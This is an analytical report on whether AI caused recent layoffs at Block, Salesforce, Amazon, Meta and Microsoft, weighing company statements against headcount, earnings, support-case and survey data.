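| 2024 | 11,400 | $8.9 billion | $780,000 |
| 2025 | just over 10,000 | $10.4 billion | about $1,000,000 |

Dorsey has a reasonable case if judged by gross profit per employee, which hardly changed while Block was hiring fastest and then roughly doubled by 2025. At its 2019 ratio, Block would have needed about 21,000 people to earn its 2025 gross profit, about twice as many as it had. By 2022, gross profit had grown almost exactly as fast as the workforce, which also counts against the simplest version of the overhiring explanation.

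Gross profit per employee makes Block look more efficient in recent years than it was, however, because much of its growth came from lending. A loan made automatically through an app brings in income without requiring many more employees. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, gross profit rose by $619 million, and $436 million of the increase came from the division that includes lending. Block also records loan losses as an operating expense, so its gross profit includes income from lending without subtracting what borrowers fail to repay. A company can double its gross profit per employee through lending and still have too many people in its older businesses.

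The ratio also doesn't show how many employees Block needed. Block may have been overstaffed in 2019 too, in which case returning to that year's ratio would not have removed the surplus. Dorsey's claim that he corrected the problem in 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the later cuts. Block cut another 931 jobs in March 2025 and was preparing to cut up to 1,000 more in February 2026. Most likely, Block had removed much of the pandemic surplus by 2026 and was still working on the rest.

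Investors gave Dorsey another reason to cut. Block's shares were down about 37% over the year in early February, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* in The Block, an unrelated cryptocurrency news site. They rose nearly 18% the day after the company announced the larger cut. A Guardian column excerpted by Briefly also cited the fall in the price of bitcoin, of which Block owned about 8,500 coins. Bitcoin is a weak explanation, since the company's bitcoin business produced only 4% of its gross profit in late 2025. The share price is a better explanation, but shareholders also wanted lower costs at many companies that didn't dismiss two fifths of their staff.

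### Results since February

Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter of 2026 because of $852 million in charges for the layoffs and for legal matters. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out such charges, rose to $923 million in the third quarter, from $480 million a year earlier, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). The company raised its full-year gross profit forecast to $12.63 billion, or more than $2 million for each of the roughly 6,000 employees it had planned to keep.

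Block's spending on product development fell 11% in the third quarter while its gross profit rose 22%. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, took this as a sign that AI was doing the work of the dismissed staff. But dismissing developers cuts development spending whatever the reason for the layoffs, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

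That attribution probably understates the layoffs' contribution. Third-quarter gross profit was about $575 million higher than a year earlier, while losses on loans and transactions were about $240 million higher. Those changes alone would have raised adjusted operating income by about $335 million, but it rose by $443 million, so lower spending elsewhere contributed roughly $100 million. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or at least $200 million a quarter, so higher spending on other things, such as marketing, may have offset part of the saving.

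Reallocating money from staff to AI is a poor explanation for Block's cut. Block didn't need the money for data centres. In the twelve months to March 2026 it spent $154 million on property and equipment of all kinds, less than a fifth of the yearly saving it expected from the cut. It spent four times as much, $636 million, on buying back its own shares in the first quarter alone. Its software and cloud computing bills rose, probably partly because of AI, but by less than it saved on product-development staff.

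If the tools could not do the work, Block's systems or products might have suffered. The company instead reported that the rate of incidents after a software change was over 40% lower in the first quarter than in the previous one, and that it kept falling in the two months after the layoffs. Block credited both AI and its work on reliability. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents, because engineers were making many more changes. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026).

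Block made all of these performance claims, and it has a commercial interest in them. In the autumn it launched Builderlab, a service that sells its internal AI tools to other companies, and it expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. The layoffs are now part of the sales pitch, because potential customers will want to know whether Block itself manages with fewer people.

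By mid-March, Block had rehired about four of the people it laid off. One employee learned that the layoff had been a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Crypto Briefing's *Jack Dorsey's Block brings back a few workers after mass layoffs* reports that Richard Hesse, the only person left in his area after the cuts, persuaded the company's leaders to bring colleagues back. AI was evidently not doing those colleagues' work. But four people is only 0.1% of the 4,000 laid off, and a cut this fast would have produced some mistakes even if AI could do most of the work.

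On 4 November, the day after reporting its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, but did not disclose how many. Baller Alert lists customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content among the affected teams. The internal message mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. Language models can plausibly do routine customer service work, so this smaller cut may be a clearer case of substitution than the one in February. It also undermines Dorsey's argument for cutting only once. Either the managers misjudged in February how many people they needed, or the tools improved enough by November that Block needed fewer.

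### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

Block's good results since February fit both explanations. The company should run well without the 4,000 people if AI can do their work, or if Block never needed them. Twitter kept operating after Elon Musk dismissed most of its staff in 2022 and 2023, when AI tools could have replaced few of them. A collapse in Block's service would have counted against both explanations and suggested that the company had cut staff in the expectation of AI tools that weren't ready.

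A better test would track what happened to the dismissed employees' work. Suppose a team of 100 handled 50,000 customer disputes a month and Block cut it to 60. If the team still closes 50,000 disputes and software now settles 20,000 without help, software has replaced labor. If software settles no more than it did before, the team had spare capacity or the remaining 60 are working harder. If Block has abandoned the project that the other 40 worked on, AI had little to do with those cuts. Block has published figures of this kind for code changes, but its May letter has none for other work, and doesn't break down the layoffs by team or report spending on contractors.

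A second test is whether other companies made similar cuts, since they can buy much the same AI models. If the tools alone justified cutting 40% of the staff, similar cuts should appear at companies that never overhired. Dorsey wrote that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Nine months later, the year's announced cuts across all US industries were below 700,000, whereas cuts of 40% at most companies would have totaled tens of millions. The year he gave isn't over, and other managers may be slower or more cautious. So far, though, Block looks unusual, which suggests that its history and its chief executive mattered as well as the tools.

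The rate at which Block was already shrinking gives a rough idea of what it might have done without the new models. It shrank by somewhat under 3,000 people between late 2023 and February 2026, or about 1,300 a year, and at that rate it would have taken about three more years to reach 6,000 employees. So ordinary cost-cutting can account for perhaps a third of the cuts Dorsey announced in February. The rest came sooner than they would have at the earlier rate, and the best available explanation is his belief in what AI would soon be able to do.

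## Salesforce: AI agents in customer support

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service, including Agentforce, an AI product that answers customers' questions. At the end of August 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the company's own support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Agentforce and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, with nearly identical satisfaction scores, according to Mitchell's *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (2025).

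Salesforce's customer support cuts are the clearest candidate among the big tech cuts for AI replacing workers. Support work comes in separate cases, so a company can count how many the software resolves and how many still need a person.

### How a support agent works

When a customer types a question on Salesforce's help site, a language model identifies the customer's request and matches it to a topic, which comes with instructions and a list of permitted actions. According to Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started*, the software then retrieves relevant help articles, product documents and data on the customer's account, which the model uses to write an answer. The version that Salesforce sells to other companies can also act, for example by updating an order or booking an appointment. If the agent can't solve the problem, or the customer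 asks for a person, it passes the conversation to a support engineer.

Much of the difficulty comes from the documents the agent searches and the rules it follows. Managers told the technology news site VentureBeat in July 2025 that the help site had 740,000 pieces of content, including so many articles on resetting passwords that the agent struggled to pick the right one. Salesforce had also told the agent not to discuss competitors, so it refused to help customers connect Salesforce to Microsoft Teams.

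At first the agent handed only 1% of conversations to people, and the managers celebrated. Then they read the conversations and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. They made it easier to reach someone, and the rate rose to about 5%.

### What Salesforce has reported

Salesforce launched Agentforce on its help site in October 2024. It has since given several figures for how often Agentforce resolves a question without a person.

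| Period | Conversations | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to July 2025 | 1 million | 84% |
| One week in September 2025 | 61,000 | 64% |
| First year | 2.6 million | 63% |
| Launch to June 2026 | 4.3 million | 70% |
| Launch to later in 2026 | over 5 million | over 63% |

The September figures in Salesforce's *How Do You Know if Your AI Agent Is Doing a Good Job?* also show 17,000 conversations, or 28%, going to people. Managers had reported 5% two months earlier. Salesforce may have changed how it counts, since it acknowledges that its measures have evolved. If the rise was real, people were taking over a growing share of the agent's conversations just as Benioff was describing a much smaller support team.

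Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff to a person, so an interaction can count as resolved when the customer gets a useless answer and leaves. The company separately tracks how often customers confirm that the agent solved their problem, which would be a better measure of work done.

### From resolved cases to jobs

Benioff's numbers look consistent at first. If Agentforce resolved 84% of its 1.5 million conversations, it resolved 1.26 million, while people handled another 1.5 million. The software's share was therefore 46%, equivalent to about 4,100 of 9,000 jobs. Using the September rate of 64% gives about 3,500 jobs.

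This calculation assumes that each conversation the software resolved would have taken an employee as long as an average case. Suppose a support team gets 100 cases a day, of which 60 take ten minutes and 40 take two hours, for a total of 90 hours of work. If an agent resolves any 60 of them, the company could truthfully advertise a 60% resolution rate, but the work saved depends on which cases they are. Resolving the 60 short cases saves 10 hours, or 11% of the work. Resolving 60% of each kind saves 60%, and resolving all the long cases and 20 of the short ones saves 93%.

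At the September pace, Agentforce was resolving about two million conversations a year. If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, 4,000 people supply 6.8 million hours, so to replace them, each resolved conversation would have had to save more than three hours of work. If each conversation saved ten minutes, Agentforce would replace about 200 people, and if each saved an hour, about 1,200.

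Some Salesforce cases probably do take hours. Salesforce says its support team receives around two million requests a year, which is only about one per working day for each of 9,000 people. But many of those are presumably technical problems that an agent can't solve by finding an article. Automation has tended to handle the easy cases first. The testing company eSkill says in *How the contact center workforce went from heyday to hard times* that typical service calls are about 80% longer than in 2003 because self-service and AI have removed the simple ones.

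The calculation also assumes that every customer who used Agentforce would otherwise have contacted a person, but Salesforce's own figures suggest otherwise. By July 2025 the agent had resolved about 840,000 conversations in nine months, when the support team would normally have received about 1.5 million requests. If each resolved conversation had replaced a request, cases should have fallen by more than half. VentureBeat reported that they fell by 5%. Tableau, a Salesforce subsidiary, mentions a 2% rise in traffic to the site, so cases fell by about 7% relative to visits.

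Most of the conversations must have replaced something else, probably customers' own searches for an answer. Misty Fierro, a consultant and satisfied user whom Salesforce quotes, said she would usually have read four or five posts on the community page, so Agentforce saved her time rather than a support engineer's.

A 5% fall in cases corresponds to about 450 of the 9,000 jobs, close to the 500 engineers Salesforce had by then moved to other work. *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025) reports Benioff as saying that support costs had fallen 17% since the start of 2025. If costs move with staff numbers, that is about 1,500 jobs, although employees who left partway through the year would still have drawn some pay. In April 2026, *AI's next act* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cited annualised savings of $100 million, which would be only $25,000 for each of 4,000 jobs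 even if all of it came from support.

All of these estimates could be too low. Agentforce's weekly conversations rose by about a third between July and September, AI may have helped the remaining staff work faster, and a growing company might have hired more support engineers without AI. Still, the evidence fits AI replacing several hundred to 1,500 jobs much better than it fits AI replacing 4,000.

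### Where the 4,000 people went

Benioff said how much the support team had shrunk, which many news outlets reported in headlines as 4,000 layoffs. Salesforce later wrote that the team had "shrunk through attrition and redeployment". Hundreds of support engineers moved to sales, professional services and other customer-facing work, and Salesforce did not fill some jobs after people quit.

Salesforce did lay off some workers. Larger employers in the United States must give advance notice of a mass layoff, and AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, mentions notices for 262 jobs in San Francisco. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports another 93 job cuts in Washington state that September. These 355 jobs equal about 9% of the 4,000, and not all of them were necessarily in support.

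The known departures don't easily add up to Benioff's figure. He was describing a period of about eight months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. If a fifth of the support team quit each year, about 1,200 would have left in that time. Adding 500 redeployed engineers and 355 layoffs gives roughly 2,050, which leaves nearly 2,000 people unaccounted for. They may have lost jobs outside the United States, where these layoff notices aren't required, or Benioff may have been counting over a longer period or rounding up considerably. One former employee accused him of lying and called the AI "not ready for primetime", Mitchell reported.

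AI can replace jobs without layoffs. If software takes over the work of 500 support engineers and they all move to sales, AI has removed 500 support jobs, though nobody has become unemployed. AI has also replaced a job if the company leaves it empty but would have filled it without AI. Whether the company lays people off, moves them or leaves jobs empty matters a great deal to employees and applicants, but it doesn't change whether AI did the work.

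Outsourcing would be different, because people would still do the work, but for another employer. AI can make outsourcing easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software overcomes language barriers. Salesforce's help site now translates live conversations between customers and its engineers, so they no longer need to share a language. Salesforce doesn't mention contractors in its accounts of the smaller team, and Benioff's figure of 5,000 may not include them.

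Investors may also have affected the timing. Boldstart's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps* pointed to new pressure from activist investors, who buy shares to push for changes such as lower costs.

### More cuts and some doubts

By the end of 2025 Salesforce's executives were speaking more cautiously about the technology. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior product marketing executive, in remarks first reported by The Information and summarised in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She cited the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. The company was moving some Agentforce tasks to fixed rules, which limit what the model can decide. According to Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Salesforce called this account an oversimplification. Software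 that follows fixed rules can also replace workers, but only for tasks that someone has specified in advance.

Salesforce's 2026 layoffs were mostly unrelated to customer support. In June, the company cut jobs in several product groups, including the one that makes Agentforce, according to *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026). In August, it gave notice of 133 more cuts in Washington and California. The Washington jobs were largely in engineering, Stan reported, and in the filing Salesforce ruled out relocation and contracting out as causes but did not mention AI. The company made further cuts in November without disclosing the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Lays Off Manager Whose Last Day Falls on Her 12th Work Anniversary* (2026).

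Salesforce's total headcount grew from 76,400 in January 2025 to about 80,000 in August 2026, though some of those employees probably came with Informatica, a data company it bought. Quarterly revenue rose 13% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Salesforce was hiring in sales and professional services, and in April 2026 it was still describing how it had left support jobs unfilled.

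Salesforce also uses its own support team to advertise Agentforce. When it launched a ready-made support agent in June 2026, it cited its use of the product on its own help site as evidence that it worked. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* noted that nobody had independently audited the 70% resolution rate. Also in June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, another maker of support agents, which gave it even more reason to persuade customers that such agents save labour.

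Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for the new agent, according to CX Today, so two million resolutions a year would cost a customer $4 million. If those resolutions really replaced 4,000 employees, Salesforce would be charging $1,000 a year for each employee replaced. The $2 price looks more like the price of a short, simple case than of three hours of an engineer's time, although competition can push a price far below what a product is worth to the buyer.

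### Klarna and the call centres

Salesforce contrasts its own approach with that of Klarna, a Swedish payments company that it says replaced 700 customer service employees with AI and then started hiring people again. Mitchell adds that Klarna reportedly had employees from marketing, engineering and legal answering the phones. The AI may still have done useful work, depending on how many people Klarna brought back. Bringing back 50 would suggest that AI had taken over most of the work, while 600 would suggest that it had taken over very little.

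Other companies have used similar tools without cutting staff. ServiceNow, a rival of Salesforce, kept its support headcount steady while AI handled 75% of queries, according to observers cited by Mitchell. When AI resolves a large share of queries, customers may ask more questions, or employees may have more time for difficult ones.

Support jobs have begun a slow decline worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office work until ChatGPT's release. It then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

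That comparison makes a general slump in office hiring an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as older kinds of self-service or a fall in customer calls after the pandemic boom in online shopping. AI is a more plausible cause here than in most occupations, because the tools demonstrably answer routine questions.

The decline is smaller than would be expected if AI agents could already replace two fifths of a typical support team. Salesforce had unusually good conditions for them, with a large library of written answers and customers who are used to software, so other companies may follow more slowly. In the Philippines, where outsourcing firms do much of the world's phone support, the industry was still growing in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though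 that figure also includes IT and back-office work.

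## Amazon: 30,000 corporate jobs and several explanations

Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. That was almost 9% of its corporate staff, which Fortune (2025) put at about 350,000 of its 1.56 million employees. Benioff had credited AI with shrinking Salesforce's support team, but Amazon's executives mostly denied that AI was behind their cuts. A few months earlier, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had forecast that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce.

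### Amazon's statements in order

| Date | Event | Amazon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy's memo to employees | AI should reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years" |
| 28 October 2025 | 14,000 job cuts | Too many layers, money for the "biggest bets", and AI as a reason to be leaner |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy's call with analysts | Culture, and not AI "right now, at least" |
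| 28 January 2026 | 16,000 job cuts | Teams finishing the changes they began in October |

In the June memo, Jassy predicted that Amazon would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He expected a smaller total, though he admitted that it was hard to know where this would end up. He wrote that Amazon was "still at the relative beginning" and that many of the AI agents he had in mind did not exist yet. The company had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, including a new version of its customer service chatbot, but he gave no figure for how much work they had taken over.

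Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced the October cuts in a message on the company's website. She said they continued an effort begun in 2024 to remove layers of management and bureaucracy, and that the company was shifting resources to its biggest bets. To explain why Amazon was cutting jobs while doing well, she said AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner. In its summary of Hart's *Amazon is cutting 14,000 corporate jobs*, The Verge described Galetti as "blaming AI for the layoffs".

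Two days later, Jassy told analysts the decision was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven", GeekWire reported. He said Amazon's rapid growth had added layers of managers, who slowed decisions and weakened the authority of the people doing the work.

Galetti did not mention AI when she announced another 16,000 cuts in January, in a message published by Amazon (2026). In an emailed statement quoted by Newsday, the company said that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", which means that it could have been the reason for some. If the vast majority means 90%, AI could have been the reason for up to 1,600 of the 16,000 cuts, and if it means 95%, for up to 800.

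In February 2024, 16 months before Jassy's memo, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, was already open to more job cuts. Amazon had just had the most profitable quarter in its history, and he told reporters that the company would keep investing in new areas, but carefully, and look for efficiencies, Fortune (2024) reported. Amazon's spending on AI has climbed since then, which gives the company more reason to look for savings elsewhere.

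### Smaller rounds later in 2026

Galetti wrote in January that Amazon did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months. The later rounds were much smaller. In October 2026 the company cut jobs in customer service, seller support and retail engineering, among other teams (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*). *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) put the total at fewer than 1,000 in the United States, India and the United Kingdom.

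On 1 December Amazon laid off hundreds more, mostly in retail, e-commerce and human resources. Some of them worked on books and the Kindle (EconoTimes, *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent*, 2026). A spokesman attributed the cuts to team structure (KIRO 7, *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026), and the company again denied that AI was behind them (Grace L., *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, 2026). In November Amazon had also filed a notice of 95 layoffs in Washington State, but these were part of cuts it had already announced, so adding them to the total would count them twice.

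The October layoffs include the most plausible case of AI replacing workers, since Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI by mid-2025. But as at Salesforce, the number of questions the chatbot resolves would not show how much of the employees' work it has taken over.

Amazon also cut jobs in 2026 in the group that develops its own AI models, while its AI spending kept rising. According to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*, two of the group's leaders had left and Amazon had merged it with teams working on chips and quantum computing. Peter DeSantis, who runs the combined organisation, conceded that Amazon's models had not been at the very frontier for the most demanding work. A reorganisation after disappointing results explains these cuts better than AI replacing the researchers does.

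### Explanations that fit together

The case for the management-layers explanation is strong because the problem is older than the AI tools. Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire, and the company cut 27,000 corporate jobs in 2022 and 2023. Jassy had told colleagues that parts of the company were still "unwieldy". Fortune (2026) considered corporate bloat a more likely cause of the recent cuts than automation. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) attributed the layoffs partly to hiring after the pandemic.

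Fewer layers, anticipation and reallocation can all explain the same job cut. A director might choose to remove a layer of managers because it slows decisions, do it this year because she expects AI to take over much of the managers' reporting, and spend the savings on computing power.

Jassy's denial of a financial motive is harder to reconcile with Galetti's remark about shifting resources. He may have meant only that Amazon wasn't short of money, which was true. Quarterly revenue had risen 13% to $180.2 billion. But a profitable company can still move money from salaries to servers. Even at a generous $250,000 a year per job, though, cutting 30,000 jobs would save $7.5 billion a year, only about 5% of the $147 billion in capital spending that analysts had expected from Amazon in 2026.

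"AI did the work" and "not AI-driven" can both be true of the same round of layoffs only if they apply to different jobs, a distinction people often miss when they discuss the total. Intelligibberish's blog post *Companies Are Blaming AI for Layoffs. The Numbers Tell a Different Story* (2026) lists Amazon's 16,000 cuts among those for which the employer cited AI, but Galetti's message contains no such claim.

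By "not right now", Jassy could have meant that AI was not yet doing the work of the people leaving, which fits his June forecast. He could also have meant that expectations about AI played no part in the layoffs, but that doesn't fit Galetti's message of two days earlier. On the same call, he also said that the transformation in technology made it more important to be lean, so the first meaning is more likely.

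Amazon has reasons both to credit AI for the cuts and to play down its role. It sells AI services and would benefit from looking like a successful user of them, but employees may resist tools they think will replace them. New York asks employers about AI in layoff notices, so Amazon's notices there offer another check on its account. The history suggests that Amazon would have cut thousands of corporate jobs without AI. Jassy's expectations probably made the cuts larger or brought them forward, but nothing Amazon has published shows by how much.

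### Why a manager might cut before the tool works

Laying off staff before AI can do their work can lose a company money. Suppose that Tillbrook, the invented hotel-software company, expects an AI assistant to do the work of 100 support staff a year from now. Those staff cost $15 million a year and do work worth $18 million to the company. If Tillbrook lays them off today, it will be $3 million worse off after a year than if it had waited, even if the assistant arrives on time.

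If the assistant fails, Tillbrook has paid severance for nothing and has to recruit replacements at $40,000 each and train them at $50,000 each. That adds $9 million, for a total loss of $12 million. With a one in three chance of failure, cutting early costs $6 million on average, so a manager who does it anyway must expect some other benefit.

The layoffs may have the benefit of forcing people to use the tool. Learning new software is extra work that a fully staffed team can avoid, but a team that has lost a third of its people may have no other way to keep up. Jassy's memo asked employees to work out "how to get more done with scrappier teams". He had also pushed teams to automate some warehouse tasks faster. Del Rey (2025), a Fortune journalist who covers Amazon, thought this could let the company do more with less over time.

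Planning cycles are another reason to cut jobs before an AI tool is ready. When Jassy announced an earlier round of cuts, he presented it as the result of that year's planning. A company that sets its 2026 budget in the autumn of 2025 has to guess what its software will be able to do by the end of 2026. Layoffs also take time. Amazon gave most of the employees affected in October 90 days to look for another job inside the company, so a manager who wants the savings to start when the tool does must begin months earlier. These delays justify cutting jobs a few months ahead of a tool that is nearly ready, but not several years ahead of one that nobody has built.

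Executives may also want to show investors that their AI spending is paying off. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said many chief executives use layoffs to demonstrate quick returns from AI. In that case, the announcement itself brings the benefit, before anyone can check the forecast.

The calculation changes if the company already has too many people. If the 100 employees' work is worth only $12 million a year, laying them off saves Tillbrook a net $3 million a year, even if the assistant never works. That covers the $4 million in severance after 16 months. Amazon's managers may have seen it this way. If they thought the extra layers were slowing the company down, they would have seen little risk in being wrong about AI. But they would also have had a good reason to cut those jobs without AI.

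Tillbrook's severance of $40,000 a person may be low for a large tech company. Amazon recorded a severance-related charge of $1.8 billion in the quarter it reported that October, or about $129,000 per job if the charge covered only the 14,000. Layoffs also affect the employees who stay. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) described an analysis of millions of job-satisfaction reviews, along with company results and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. The researcher and colleagues concluded that AI-linked layoffs turn employees against AI, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the best predictors of whether a company that uses it becomes more productive. They think the damage cancels out any expected gain.

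That is a strong conclusion to draw from this kind of data, because companies that announce AI layoffs may already have unhappier staff or worse prospects than those that don't, and people who post reviews after a layoff are not typical employees. Still, the mechanism is plausible. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) pointed out that most companies don't yet know how to get the most from AI and need their employees' creativity to find out. Layoffs damage those employees' morale and commitment. Cutting jobs to force people to adopt AI may therefore make them use the tools more but help less in working out how to make them useful.

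### Two surveys of executives

A survey published by Harvard Business Review in January 2026 suggests that Amazon is not unusual in acting on a forecast. The survey covered 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025. According to Intelligibberish (2026), 60% had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while only 2% of the cuts followed results from using it.

The blog is inconsistent about what the 2% measures. Elsewhere it applies the figure to companies that cut jobs, and to executives. Two per cent would be about 20 people if it covers all the executives, or 12 if it covers only the roughly 600 who had cut jobs. A survey can measure the share of cuts only if it asks how many jobs each company eliminated, so the 2% is probably a share of the executives. On any reading, cuts made in anticipation were far more common than cuts that followed results.

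How much more common anticipatory cuts appear depends on how the survey worded its question. An executive who trimmed a budget for several reasons, AI among them, could agree that the cut was "in anticipation of AI". If respondents could choose only one answer, those who had seen some results from AI and expected more could report only one of the two. Many may not have known what their tools had achieved, since 44% said that generative AI was the kind of AI whose economic value was hardest to measure. The survey also gives a company that cut ten jobs the same weight as one that cut 10,000, so its percentages can't be applied to the number of jobs lost.

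In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or autonomous technologies. About 80% of the executives reported workforce reductions, according to Gartner (2026), which did not give the wording of the question.

That figure does not measure the share of companies that cut jobs because of AI. Gartner reported no comparison group of similar companies without these tools, and most companies of that size cut some jobs from time to time. Fortune (2026) interpreted the survey as showing that many had reduced their workforce regardless of AI adoption.

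Gartner's more informative finding is that companies reporting higher returns from AI were about as likely to have cut staff as those reporting small or negative returns. If companies were laying people off because AI had taken over those employees' work, layoffs should have been more common where AI worked best. The similar rates fit better with layoffs made in anticipation of what AI will do, or with ordinary cost-cutting. The comparison isn't conclusive, because AI can also raise returns by increasing sales, and Gartner did not report whether the cuts were equally deep.

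Both surveys are from 2025, before the newer models that Dorsey said changed his mind at Block. The share of job cuts made after AI produced real results may have risen since.

### If the forecast is wrong, did AI cause the layoff?

A company might dismiss a team of 20 because its managers expect AI agents to do the team's work by the summer. Even if the agents can't do the work by then, AI still caused the layoff by the counterfactual test, because nobody would have made the forecast without AI. In the same way, a hurricane can cause a town to evacuate even if the storm turns out to sea.

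The opposite case is that managers' false beliefs about AI caused the layoffs. Their competitors could buy the same AI models and kept their staff, so the difference between the companies was what the managers believed. If a shop owner dismisses a cashier over a theft that never happened, the theft didn't cause the dismissal. *What's Really Behind The So-Called "AI Layoffs"?* also argues that a company isn't cutting jobs "because you're doing AI" if it is saving money in an uncertain economy or has not updated the way it works.

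The essay is right about a company that would have cut the jobs anyway to save money and is relabelling the cuts by attributing them to AI. It is less convincing about a company that would have kept everyone if its managers hadn't known about AI agents.

AI exists, as the hurricane did, but the ability the managers counted on is as imaginary as the theft. So it is reasonable to say that AI caused the layoff, as long as nobody takes this as evidence that AI can do the work. The managers' reasons for believing AI had that ability also matter. If they had tested an agent that was improving every month and then stalled, the technology contributed a lot to their mistake. If they were copying a rival's press release, they might have made the same cut even if no agent had worked anywhere.

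Many forecasts will turn out to be early rather than wrong. If the agents can do the team's work two years later than expected, AI will still have replaced those jobs, but the company will have lost two years of work. Jassy's forecast covered "the next few years", so it could not yet have failed by December 2026. Amazon's hiring will be a better guide than its statements. If the company starts refilling the jobs it cut, its managers either expected too much of AI or removed layers that it needed.

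## Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: job cuts alongside data-centre spending

Meta, Microsoft and Oracle cut nearly 40,000 jobs between them in little more than a year, while spending more on data centres than ever before. The layoffs saved far too little to pay for AI, although that is a popular explanation for them. The cost of AI may still have led the companies to cut jobs, and the case for this is strongest at Oracle, which was borrowing heavily.

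### Meta

In January, Meta cut about 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs, the division that works on virtual reality and the metaverse, Meta's planned network of virtual worlds. The Irish Times reported that Meta was moving the money to AI devices. The jobs were cut because Meta had decided to make different products, not because AI had taken over the workers' tasks. Reality Labs was losing more than $4 billion a quarter, so Meta had a reason to change products even without AI.

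In May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, just over a tenth of its staff. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) says the cuts were meant to offset AI investments, and adds that Meta might move another 7,000 people into AI-related roles. If it did, almost as many people changed jobs inside Meta as left, which suggests that it wanted a different workforce as well as a cheaper one. Meta was also monitoring employees' computer use to train its AI systems, and some employees called this "incredibly demoralizing". Meta probably hopes to use the data to automate office work later, but it would need the data less if AI were already doing that work.

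Meta (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $60.8 billion, up 28% from a year earlier, so weak sales don't explain the May cut. Total costs rose 55%, and research and development costs alone rose by $8.7 billion. The company's headcount of 75,472 at the end of June still included the 8,000 employees who were leaving. Without them, it was about 67,500.

In July, 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it used AI systems to choose whom to lay off and that the selection disproportionately affected workers on medical and parental leave (Associated Press, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, 2026). If they are right, AI influenced which employees Meta laid off, but not necessarily how many, so a court could rule in their favour without deciding whether AI caused the layoffs.

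### Microsoft

Microsoft began its 2026 cuts in April by offering voluntary early retirement to long-serving US staff. The offer was open to employees at senior director level or below whose age and years at the company added up to 70 or more. About 8,750 people qualified, and Fortune (2026) reported that about a third accepted. In a memo, Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, presented the offer as a chance to leave "on their own terms" (Washington Examiner, *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI*, 2026). The company had already eliminated more than 15,000 positions in 2025 and frozen hiring in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

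Buyouts have a legal advantage over layoffs. Fortune (2026) explained in an article on Microsoft's offer that an employer that lays people off may have to evaluate each person's skills and performance to reduce the risk of lawsuits, whereas volunteers select themselves. But the employer can't choose who goes, and the people who take the money may be the ones it most wanted to keep.

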